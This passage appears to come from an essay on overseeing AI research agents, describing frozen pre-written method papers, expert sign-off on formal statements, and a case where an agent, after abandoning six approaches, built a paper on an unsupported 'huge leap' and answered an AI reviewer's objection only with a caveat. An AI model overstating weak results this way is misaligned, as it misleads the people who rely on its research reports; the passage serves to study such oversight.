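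Some research can be rearranged to look more like this. Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, and froze the text so that the agent couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. A team can also ask an expert to approve a formal statement before agents spend days proving it. In the project on tables, an expert could have read the agent's reasoning at hour 14, when it had given up all six approaches and still had 110 hours left, and objected to the "huge leap" before the agent built a paper on it. Nobody has tested whether the agent would have acted on that objection. When an AI reviewer raised the same one, the agent responded by adding a caveat.
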